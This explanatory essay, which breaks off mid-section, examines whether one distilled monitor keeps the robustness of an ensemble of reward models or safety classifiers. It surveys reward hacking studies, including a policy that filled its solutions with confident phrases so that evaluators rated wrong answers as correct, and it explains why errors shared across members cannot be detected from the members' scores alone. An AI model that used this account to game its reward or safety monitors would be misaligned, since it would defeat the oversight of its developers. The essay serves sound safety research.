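# Whether a single distilled monitor keeps the robustness of an ensemble of reward models or safety classifiers

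## Reward models, safety classifiers, ensembles and distillation

A *reward model* scores a response to a prompt by predicting how much people would prefer it. A *safety classifier* estimates whether a prompt, a response or a whole exchange is harmful. Both are *monitors*, meaning models that score another model's inputs, outputs or actions. The language model being monitored is the *policy*. Developers often train the policy to raise the monitor's score, or use the score to choose among the policy's responses.

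Every monitor makes errors, and a policy optimized to score well can exploit them, raising its score while its responses stay the same or get worse. This is usually called *reward hacking*. Combining the scores of several monitors gives some protection, because a response that exploits one monitor's errors often doesn't exploit the others'. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that five reward models together were significantly more robust than one, although some hacks worked against all five.

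Five monitors also cost about five times as much to run as one of the same size. To keep the protection at lower cost, a developer can train a single small model to imitate the combined score, and then run only that model. The copy may agree with the five on nearly everything the developer thinks to check, and still give high scores to responses that the five together would have scored low.

### How developers train the monitors

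Training a reward model starts with people comparing responses. An annotator sees a prompt x with two responses, A and B, and marks the better one. The model turns each response into a number r, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

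Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a reward model could add 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt and fit the annotators' choices equally well. This is harmless for a single model, but if one member of an ensemble scores two responses at 1 and 2 while another scores them at 11 and 12, the minimum or median of the raw scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

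A safety classifier learns from single examples, each with a label such as "harmful" or "harmless", and training pushes its estimated probability towards the label. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, trained one on 123,093 labelled examples of text and images, and the finished model returns one number, the probability that a response is harmful. Other developers take a language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" and read the probability off its first word. In the version that Wang and Li (2025) describe in *OpenGuardrails*, the model has a raw score, or *logit*, for each of the two words, u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", and

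P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

which is the same as σ(u − s), the Bradley-Terry formula with two words in place of two responses.

The operator then picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more harm but also refuses more innocent requests. Many developers use 0.5, which may be a poor choice. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, two widely used classifiers reached their best balance of missed harm and false alarms at a threshold near 0.1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) instead chose the threshold from a tolerable refusal rate, setting it where the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use.

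If a distilled safety classifier gets a probability slightly wrong, its verdict changes only for inputs near the decision threshold. But when a distilled reward model ranks responses, a small error anywhere near the top of the ranking can change which response comes first.

### Combining monitors and copying the combination

An *ensemble* is a set of monitors, its *members*, whose scores a developer merges into one *aggregate score*. The simplest method is to take the mean. The median limits the effect of a single extreme score, the minimum uses only the lowest score, and the mean minus the standard deviation lowers a response's score when the members' scores differ. Members can be different kinds of monitor. Cunningham and colleagues paired a separate fine-tuned classifier with a *linear probe*, a very small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, and report that the pair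 can be more robust than either alone.

*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of another model or an ensemble, the *teacher*. The name and the standard recipe come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators on compressing large ensembles. The developer runs the teacher on a collection of inputs, the *transfer set*, records its outputs, and trains the student to match them. The transfer set needs no human labels, since the teacher supplies the targets. These targets also carry more information than a label such as "harmful", because a score of 0.6 or 0.99 also shows how clear the case was.

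For a classifier, the basic loss has two parts:

loss = α × (label loss) + (1 − α) × (teacher loss)

teacher loss = −T² × Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ

The label loss is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong label, and α sets its weight. When α is zero, the student learns only from the teacher. In the teacher loss, pⱼ and qⱼ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class j after both have divided their logits by a *temperature* T. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so small differences between unlikely classes count for more in training. The factor T² keeps the size of the training signal roughly constant when T changes. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) handle an ensemble teacher by averaging its members' probabilities and using the average as the teacher's output.

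Hinton and his colleagues showed that, at high temperatures, minimising this loss comes close to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits. Squared differences are also easy to use with reward models, which output a single number. The student minimises the average of (student's score − aggregate score)² over the transfer set. A developer could also train the student to copy more than the aggregate, such as each ensemble member's score.

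Distilling an ensemble into a single model worked well in its original setting. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A single network classified 58.9% of short audio frames correctly, the ten averaged together classified 61.1%, and a single student of the same size, distilled from the ten, classified 60.8%.

Distillation can save a lot of money. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn system that grades how well search results match a query on a scale from 0 to 4. The teacher, OpenAI's o3 with a detailed written policy, costs 92 times as much per judgement as the student, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 312,000 of the teacher's judgements. Agreement with human experts, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.76 to 0.72 for job search and from 0.77 to 0.73 for people search. However, the teacher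 is a single model, so the example shows why people distil but not whether a student keeps the protection that comes from an ensemble's several members. The engineers also measured success mainly by agreement with experts and did not choose the student for its resistance to gaming.

With an ensemble of five similar models, the saving is closer to fivefold, and greater if the student is smaller than the ensemble's members. This saving still matters because training a policy requires scoring its responses repeatedly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that an ensemble increases both running time and memory use throughout training.

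### Three kinds of pressure on a monitor

"Robust" can mean at least three things here, and they differ in who or what chooses the inputs.

One source of pressure is a policy optimised against the score. The simplest case is *best-of-n selection*, which draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each score as true quality plus error. The top-scoring response may be good, have a large error in its favour, or both. Drawing more responses gives large errors more chances to win, even though nobody is trying to cheat. Averaging over the ensemble's members shrinks the part of the error that differs between them but leaves the part they share.

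Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure more strongly, by changing the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from the original policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Best-of-n cannot drift far, because its divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for n = 64. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reinforcement learning drifted much further and showed outright reward hacking, in which the training score kept rising while a larger reward model rated the responses worse.

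A person or program can also attack a monitor with *adversarial inputs*, which are built to make a model err. A policy in training drifts towards whatever raises its average reward, whereas an attacker can search for a single weak point, using inputs unlike anything the policy would normally write. Someone attacking a safety classifier usually wants harmful content to score below its threshold.

Under *distribution shift*, the monitor receives inputs unlike those in its training data because users bring new topics or languages, or the developer releases a new policy with a different style. This involves no search, so the typical error on the new inputs matters, whereas under the other two pressures the largest error that the search can reach matters.

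Matching the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary held-out data does not show that a student withstands any of these. Eisenstein and colleagues give the clearest demonstration for optimisation. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. On a summarisation task, the 25 largest models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, at 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two of these models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 summaries more than half the time.

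*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four automatic safety judges under attacks and distribution shift. It compares their verdicts with 6,642 human labels on responses that several attack methods drew from four open-weight models. Such judges had agreed closely with humans when developers validated them, but on these responses they did only slightly better than chance on average. I would not read that as their error rate in general use, because the humans labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the easy cases. The paper also examines an attack that samples up to 10,000 responses and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. Much of this attack's apparent success came from the judge's false alarms, so best-of-n selection was again picking out the judge's errors.

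*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), where the "teacher" is a reward model guiding a policy, proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection, but that even this model can do worse than a less accurate one when a policy trains on its scores. So a result under one kind of optimisation does not necessarily hold under another.

### Measuring what the student keeps

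The *imitation error* is the student's score minus the ensemble's aggregate score on the same input. Suppose five reward models score response A at 1.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.8, a mean of 1.0. Response B exploits a flaw in one of the models, and its scores are 2.0, 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.2, a mean of 0.4. The ensemble therefore ranks A above B. The student was trained on many responses like A and scores it 1.1, an imitation error of 0.1. Its training data included nothing like B, which it scores 1.5, an imitation error of 1.1, so it ranks B above A. If responses like B are rare, the student's average imitation error will be very low, but best-of-n selection will still pick them.

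Training is meant to keep the imitation error small on the transfer set, but Stanton and colleagues found that image-classifying students often failed to match their teachers' predictions closely even when they had the capacity to do so. Wherever the error is zero, the student has the same strengths and weaknesses as the ensemble, including every mistake that all the members share. It is still unclear how large the error becomes on the inputs that a policy, an attacker or new users produce.

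Measuring how much protection a student inherits from its teacher requires a *single-model baseline*, which is a model of the student's size trained on the original labels without a teacher. Leaving it out can greatly overstate the benefit of distillation. Na's classifier, which has 2 billion parameters and no teacher, scored 77.3 on a standard measure of detecting harmful responses, slightly above the 76.6 of a 3-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. A distilled student of that size with the same score would have shown no gain over training on the labels alone.

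With that baseline in hand, the *retained share* is

(student − baseline) / (ensemble − baseline)

with all three measured under the same pressure. A value of 1 means the student kept the whole of the ensemble's advantage, 0 that it kept none, and a negative value that distillation did harm. For the speech networks above the share is 1.9 / 2.2, or 0.86, but that is a share of accuracy on ordinary data. Under best-of-n selection on the summarisation task, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the original policy's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, and in 90% with the best kind of five-member ensemble. A student of the same size as the members that reached 89% would have a retained share of 0.79; one that reached 86% would have 0.15. Nobody knows which is more realistic, and a high share on accuracy does not settle it.

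To settle the question, a study could train an ensemble of reward models, distil it, optimise the same policy separately against the ensemble, the student and a single-model baseline, and have people or an independent evaluator judge the three results. No published study appears to have done this, so we have to rely on related evidence. Theory about how errors behave under averaging and search covers the ensemble better than the student. Experiments that optimise a policy against a distilled reward model come closest, but they don't also optimise it against an ensemble teacher for comparison. Research on image classifiers includes direct attacks on distilled networks, but the inputs are pixels, which an attacker can change by tiny amounts. Work on distilled safety classifiers is closer in subject, but the more common problem there is the teacher, which may be a single large model rather than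 an ensemble, as it was at LinkedIn.

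## Why an ensemble is harder to game than one model

If one of five reward models overrates a response by 2 points and the other four score it correctly, their average is only 0.4 points too high. If all five overrate it by 2 points, the average is also 2 points too high, and the ensemble protects no better than a single model. An ensemble's resistance to gaming depends on how much its members' mistakes differ. A distilled student has no members to average, so it has to reproduce the averaged score directly, including on responses that some members would badly overrate.

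### Shared and member-specific error

Afrin and Shihab write the score that member j gives to a response as

scoreⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

where q is the response's true quality, bⱼ is an offset that is the same for every response to a given prompt, and eⱼ is an error that varies from response to response. The offset raises or lowers all the responses together, so it can't change which of them has the highest average score. The error eⱼ can, and it has two parts:

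eⱼ = c + uⱼ

The *shared error* c is the same for every member. Five reward models trained on the same comparisons might all overrate long answers because the annotators tended to prefer them. The *member-specific error* uⱼ differs between members. Because of its random starting weights, one model might overrate answers that open with a compliment, while the other four score them correctly.

Suppose each member's error has mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. If the two parts are independent, the shared part has variance ρσ² and each member-specific part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over J members leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the member-specific part by J:

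variance of the mean error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The formula also holds without the split. The variance of a sum of J errors contains J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing the total by J² gives the same expression, where ρ is now the average correlation over all pairs of members.

Fully independent members would bring the variance down to σ²/J. Comparing the two gives the *effective number of members*, which is how many independent members would do as well as the J correlated ones:

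effective members = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have long used this formula to correct for interviewing people who resemble each other. Five members with ρ = 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones, and five with ρ = 0.6 to about 1.5. Each added member helps less than the last, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.6, going from five members to a hundred raises the effective number only from about 1.5 to about 1.7.

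Averaging also increases the proportion of the error variance that the members share. With five members and ρ = 0.6, the mean error has variance 0.68σ², of which 0.60σ² is shared. The shared part is therefore 88% of the ensemble's error variance, compared with 60% of a single model's. A policy that inflates the ensemble's score has probably found a mistake that most of the members make.

### What a search can exploit

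Variance describes the typical error, whereas best-of-n selection looks for an unusually large one. Afrin and Shihab connect the two with a bound. If the ensemble picks the highest-scoring of n responses, then on average

(ensemble's score − true quality) of the chosen response ≤ b + √(2v ln n)

where b is the average offset for the prompt and v is, roughly, the variance of the mean error. The loss of true quality, compared with the best response among the n, is on average at most 2√(2v ln n). The offset drops out of this second bound because it is the same for all the candidates.

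If errors are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution with variance v, the chance that a given response's error exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2v). The chance that at least one of n responses has an error that large is at most n times that. This upper limit becomes small only once t passes √(2v ln n), so the largest of the n errors should be around that size or smaller.

For a single model with σ = 1, the bound on the error at n = 64 is 2.88. An ensemble of five lowers it to 2.38 if ρ = 0.6 and to 1.73 if ρ = 0.2. The ensemble's bound at n responses equals a single model's bound at n raised to the power of 1 over the effective number of members. Drawing 64 responses against the ensemble is therefore like drawing about 17 against one model if ρ = 0.6, and between 4 and 5 if ρ = 0.2. An ensemble of this kind slows the search a good deal, but the bound still rises with n.

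This result depends on several assumptions. The errors must be *sub-Gaussian*, meaning their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. A rare trick that earns an enormous score would violate this, and such tricks are what people worry about most. The responses must also come from a fixed distribution, although they needn't be independent of one another. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same tail condition given everything the search has observed. They say this doesn't cover a policy whose weights keep changing in response to the ensemble.

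The bound is also loose. In simulations with normally distributed errors, covering 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, the average loss of quality stayed below 12% of its bound. The bound is more useful for seeing how the quantities depend on one another than for predicting how much quality a particular policy will lose. Afrin and Shihab tried to turn a related bound into a guarantee for a real ensemble on school mathematics problems, but with 80 pairs of responses to estimate the variance, the guarantee was too weak to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs.

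For reinforcement learning there is a parallel result. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the policy that makes the best possible trade between reward and the KL penalty. This policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(reward/λ)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. An error in the reward therefore enters through an exponential. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, a penalty weight of 1 makes that response 2.7 times as likely as it should be relative to a correctly scored one. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

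Monteiro Paes and colleagues then prove that, as the number of reward models J grows, the true quality achieved by a policy optimised against their mean approaches what a perfect reward model would achieve, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√J. But the theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from a distribution whose average is the true reward, which means that c is zero in the notation above. If c isn't zero, the mean approaches q + c as J grows, and the policy is optimised for true quality plus the shared mistake. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave this kind of systematic bias to future work.

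### Why the members' scores cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot estimate c from the scores without outside information. For example, if all five reward models give long answers an extra point, the scores are identical whether long answers really are a point better or all five models have the same bias.

The general proof is the same argument with "long answers" replaced by an arbitrary pattern h that varies between responses and averages zero. Each score is the sum of a response's true quality and a member's error, so adding h to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The shared error does change, so nothing computed from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases.

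Once the members' offsets agree, disagreement between them, the usual warning sign, comes only from the member-specific part. The expected variance of the scores across members is (J − 1)/J times the variance of uⱼ and doesn't depend on c. Members can therefore disagree sharply over a response whose average score is about right, or agree closely on one they all overrate. To detect shared error, a developer needs some judgement of quality from outside the ensemble, such as human labels or answers that a program can check, though that judgement can also contain errors that complicate the comparison.

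### Four ways to combine the scores

The variance formula applies to the mean. Developers also use other rules, which give different results when members disagree. In the invented example below, five members score each response.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
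| Bad answer that fools one member | 6.0, 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.21 |
| Better answer that one member underrates | 1.8, 1.7, 1.9, 1.8, 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Bad answer that fools every member | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.94 |

The mean ranks the answer that fools one member above the sound answer, because one large enough error can outweigh four correct scores. The median ignores that error however large it is, and would fail only if three of the five members were fooled. The minimum is stricter, since a policy must fool every member to raise it. But one overly low score is enough to give a good response a low minimum, so the minimum ranks the better answer below the sound one. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises disagreement whether the outlying score is high or low, so here the better answer barely stays ahead of the sound one.

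No rule helps with the last row. All four put the answer that fools every member first.

The conservative rules also depend on members disagreeing where they are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They built each ensemble from copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new, randomly initialised final layer, and fine-tuned all of its weights on a different random half of the human comparisons between summaries. To know the right answers exactly, they used a model trained on the full dataset in place of the human annotators. Disagreement between members predicted the ensemble's error poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ordered the errors perfectly.

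Gleave and Irving also used disagreement between ensemble members to choose which comparisons to send for human labelling. Reward models trained on 4,096 comparisons chosen this way were no more accurate than those trained on the same number chosen at random. The ensemble's overall predictions were well calibrated, so the problem lay in using disagreement to find errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. They saw a trade-off, because staying close to the pretrained model lets fine-tuning work with little data but also keeps the members similar.

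### The first tests under optimisation

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of whether ensembles protect against reward hacking when a language model is optimised against them. In an artificial set-up, Coste and colleagues treated the judgements of a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels, mostly with 44 million parameters. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, trained from the same pretrained model on the same data, but with different randomly initialised final layers and a different order of examples. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often.

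They then optimised a policy using either best-of-n selection, with n as high as 12,500, or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They compared three ways of combining the ensemble's scores, using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Under best-of-n selection, ensembles improved the final true score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by 70% or more when a quarter of them were wrong. Overoptimisation occurs when the true score falls while the ensemble's score still rises. With clean labels, none of the three ways of combining scores (the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty) led to it. With noisy labels, it occurred with the mean but not with the other two, even at 12,500 responses.

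Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance between its members reduced it, but didn't prevent it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. So in this set-up the conservative ensembles let the policy move much further from its starting point before overoptimisation began.

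These results are more encouraging than later ones, perhaps partly because the ground truth was artificial. The large reward model's labels were correct by definition, apart from random flips that favoured no particular kind of response. Human annotators have consistent biases, such as a preference for length, which can push every member of an ensemble in the same direction. If the large model had such a bias, this set-up would have treated it as correct.

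Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and compared two ways of making an ensemble's members differ. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. For each task, they fine-tuned each of these models with five different seeds, producing 25 reward models. They grouped these into five-member ensembles of two kinds. In a *pretraining ensemble*, each member comes from a different pretraining run, and in a *fine-tuning ensemble*, all five come from the same run.

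On the summarisation task, a pretraining ensemble raised the win rate from 85.3% to 90%, but a fine-tuning ensemble of the same size raised it only to 87.3%. When the response that one reward model scored highest was selected from n candidates, other models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate it, while models from different runs scored it markedly lower. This fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion that much of the shared error comes from pretraining.

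The rule for combining scores mattered much less. The mean usually did best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller models on the summarisation task. Afrin and Shihab later found something similar with five publicly available reward models and best-of-32 selection on school mathematics problems. Together, the five models chose correct answers slightly more often than single models did, but none of the five other rules they tried was clearly better than the mean. The policy solved only 3% of the problems, so the test would have missed modest differences between the rules.

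Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward hacking under reinforcement learning was most common with single reward models and also frequent with fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, it appeared only when the members were of the smallest size. However, the researchers scored the responses with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it could make the same mistakes. When they used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to compare the responses instead, they found more reward hacking.

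They also looked at what the policies had learned to write. On the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human preference data were in list format. After reinforcement learning against the pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, and training against three of its members individually had the same effect. On one summarisation task, the ensemble's policy wrote summaries twice as long and copied passages twice as long from the original text. On another task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they made fewer specific claims that could be wrong. Every member rewarded that strategy, and ensembles brought little improvement on the task.

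Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples, where the training data leave the answer open. Far from the training data, the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reinforcement learning can move a policy into that region, where the members' agreement doesn't mean they are right.

### Ensembles of different models

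An obvious next step is to build the ensemble from models that different companies trained on different data. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Their policy, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote a solution, and an evaluator model answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes". The researchers used the correct answers only to track the policy's real accuracy, not to compute the reward.

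When the policy evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose quickly from about 30% to above 90%. When training continued much further, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the ensemble's reward rose. The policy had found solution templates that most of the evaluators rewarded even though the answers were wrong.

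Shared error is a more likely cause of the failure than a lenient averaging rule. Averaging logarithms gives dissent heavy weight, because an evaluator that gives "Yes" a probability of 1% contributes −4.6, while no evaluator can contribute more than zero. But the evaluators were small general-purpose models, not trained reward models, and one of them was the policy itself, so the result doesn't show how an ensemble of strong, specialised monitors would perform.

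Adding a little outside information worked much better than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with only 1% it slipped slightly. This result is expected from Afrin and Shihab's proof, since a shared error can't be detected from the evaluators' scores alone but can be detected by checking against the correct answer.

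### How many independent members real ensembles contain

Afrin and Shihab tested an ensemble of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa and one each on Gemma and Mistral. Using a separate reward model as the reference, they found that the four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent members. With best-of-32 selection, a single reward model overstated the quality of the chosen response by 1.19 on their scale for one policy and 1.27 for another. The ensemble reduced these errors to 0.80 and 0.69. The gap in quality between the chosen response and the best available one shrank much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

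Larger models' errors don't look much more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge how the sentences in a pair relate. 100 people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

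The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, a task much closer to what a reward model does. Accuracy was far higher, at 92.7%, but the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.0 independent ones, and the best single judge outperformed the panel.

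Mixing judges from different companies didn't help much, because their errors were almost as strongly correlated as those of judges from the same company. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. More elaborate voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independence, except for an unstable one that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority vote on another. People's mistakes can be less correlated. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

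*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the panel to 32 models on the same three collections of sentences. When the judges were scored only as right or wrong, the 32 were worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. Because people often disagree on these items for good reasons, the researchers also compared the spread of the judges' answers with the spread of human answers. On that measure, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels, depending on the dataset, and they estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above 4.

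Their results suggest that anyone assembling an ensemble to distil could benefit from including some less accurate models. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two, removing models ranked between first and sixth in accuracy and adding models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their errors were considerably more varied. The strongest models had been making the same mistakes, so the second or third of them added little.

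These panels voted on fixed items, with nobody optimising against them, so the counts could be too optimistic for reward hacking. An effective number averages over ordinary inputs, including many where only one member is wrong, but a policy trained against the aggregate score gains most where the members are wrong together. The counts could also be too pessimistic, because reward models trained for a particular purpose on different data might share fewer errors than general-purpose models answering the same prompt.

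### The ceiling for a perfect copy

If distillation worked perfectly, the student would return the ensemble's mean score on every possible input. That score is true quality plus the average offset, the shared error and the average of the member-specific errors. The student would therefore have the same variance v and the same bound on best-of-n selection as the ensemble. Imperfect distillation would add imitation error. With perfect distillation, the student would be as robust as the five-model ensemble, which is the most distillation can offer if the student learns only from the ensemble's scores.

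The benefit depends on ρ. With five members and a correlation of 0.2, the perfect student's typical error would be 40% smaller than a single member's. At 0.6 it would be only 18% smaller, and a developer might do better to put the effort into finding members that make different mistakes.

A student that perfectly matches an ensemble also reproduces the errors its members share. A policy trained against a perfect student of the ensemble that drove a policy to write half of its answers as lists would learn the same habit. Comparing the student's scores with the ensemble's would not expose the problem, because their scores for those answers would be identical.

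## What the student is trained to copy

Even a perfect copy of an ensemble's mean score omits how far the members disagreed. Suppose five reward models score response A at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and response B at 5, 4, 2, 0 and −1. Both means are 2, but the standard deviation is zero for A and about 2.28 for B. Under a conservative rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, the ensemble scores A at 2 and B at about −0.3, whereas a student that perfectly copies the mean scores both at 2.

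The developer can train the student to copy the mean, a conservative score, or the whole distribution of the ensemble members' scores. This choice determines what the student can learn from the ensemble.

### Three targets for a reward model

With the mean as the target, the loss for each response is

(s − m)²

where s is the student's score and m is the members' mean. The finished student returns one number. Showing it every member's score separately during training would make no difference, because for members' scores rⱼ

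average of (s − rⱼ)² = (s − m)² + variance of the members' scores

The student can't affect the variance, so training still pushes s towards m. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) derive the equivalent result for text classifiers in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*. A classifier that outputs one set of probabilities learns only the average of its teacher's predictions, and very different sets of predictions can have the same average.

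With a conservative target, the loss becomes

(s − (m − k × d))²

where d is the standard deviation of the members' scores and k sets the size of the penalty. With k = 1, the targets for A and B are 2 and about −0.3. The student is as cheap to run as before, but it now has to recognise from the text alone which responses would divide the members. If half of the transfer set resembles A, half resembles B, and the student can't distinguish them, its squared error is lowest when it scores them all at 0.86. It then underrates A by 1.14 and overrates B by the same amount.

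The developer also has to fix k before training. The student outputs only a single score, so a 1 could mean that all the members agreed on 1, or that their mean was 3 and their standard deviation 2. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) uses a related target, the worst case over a set of plausible reward models, but its student is the policy itself, so the training doesn't produce a separate monitor.

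To copy the whole distribution, the student needs more than one output. In the simplest version it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, with the loss

log σ + (average of (rⱼ − μ)²) / (2σ²)

For any σ, the best μ is the members' mean m. The loss is then log σ + d²/(2σ²), which is lowest when σ equals d. For response B, a well-trained student returns a mean of 2 and a spread of 2.28, and the developer can later subtract any multiple of the spread from the mean. The members agree exactly on response A, so the loss keeps falling as σ approaches zero. Setting a minimum spread or adding a little noise keeps the training stable.

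This loss is a special case of the method in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues, 2020), which applies to any kind of output. In that method, the student predicts a distribution over the members' outputs and needs no human labels. Alternatively, the student can have one output sⱼ for each member, trained to minimize the average of (sⱼ − rⱼ)². This keeps information that a normal distribution leaves out, such as which scores were lowest.

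| What the student copies | Output for A | Output for B | Scores the developer can compute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 | The mean |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2 | −0.28 | That score only |
| Mean and standard deviation | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2.28 | The mean minus any multiple of the standard deviation |
| Every member's score | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5, 4, 2, 0, −1 | Any combination, including the median and minimum |

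A mean and standard deviation for each response can still be misleading when the task is to rank responses. Suppose the same five members score a response C at 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0. They disagree about C as much as they do about B, but each member scores C exactly one point above B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point lead means a 73% chance that people prefer C. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, bounds this chance by combining the lowest plausible score for one response with the highest plausible score for the other. If plausible scores extend one standard deviation either side of the mean, the bounds for C against B are about 3% and 99.6%, even though all five members agree on the 73%.

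Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, propose a student that can represent such agreement. It models a member's score for input x as

score(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x) · Z

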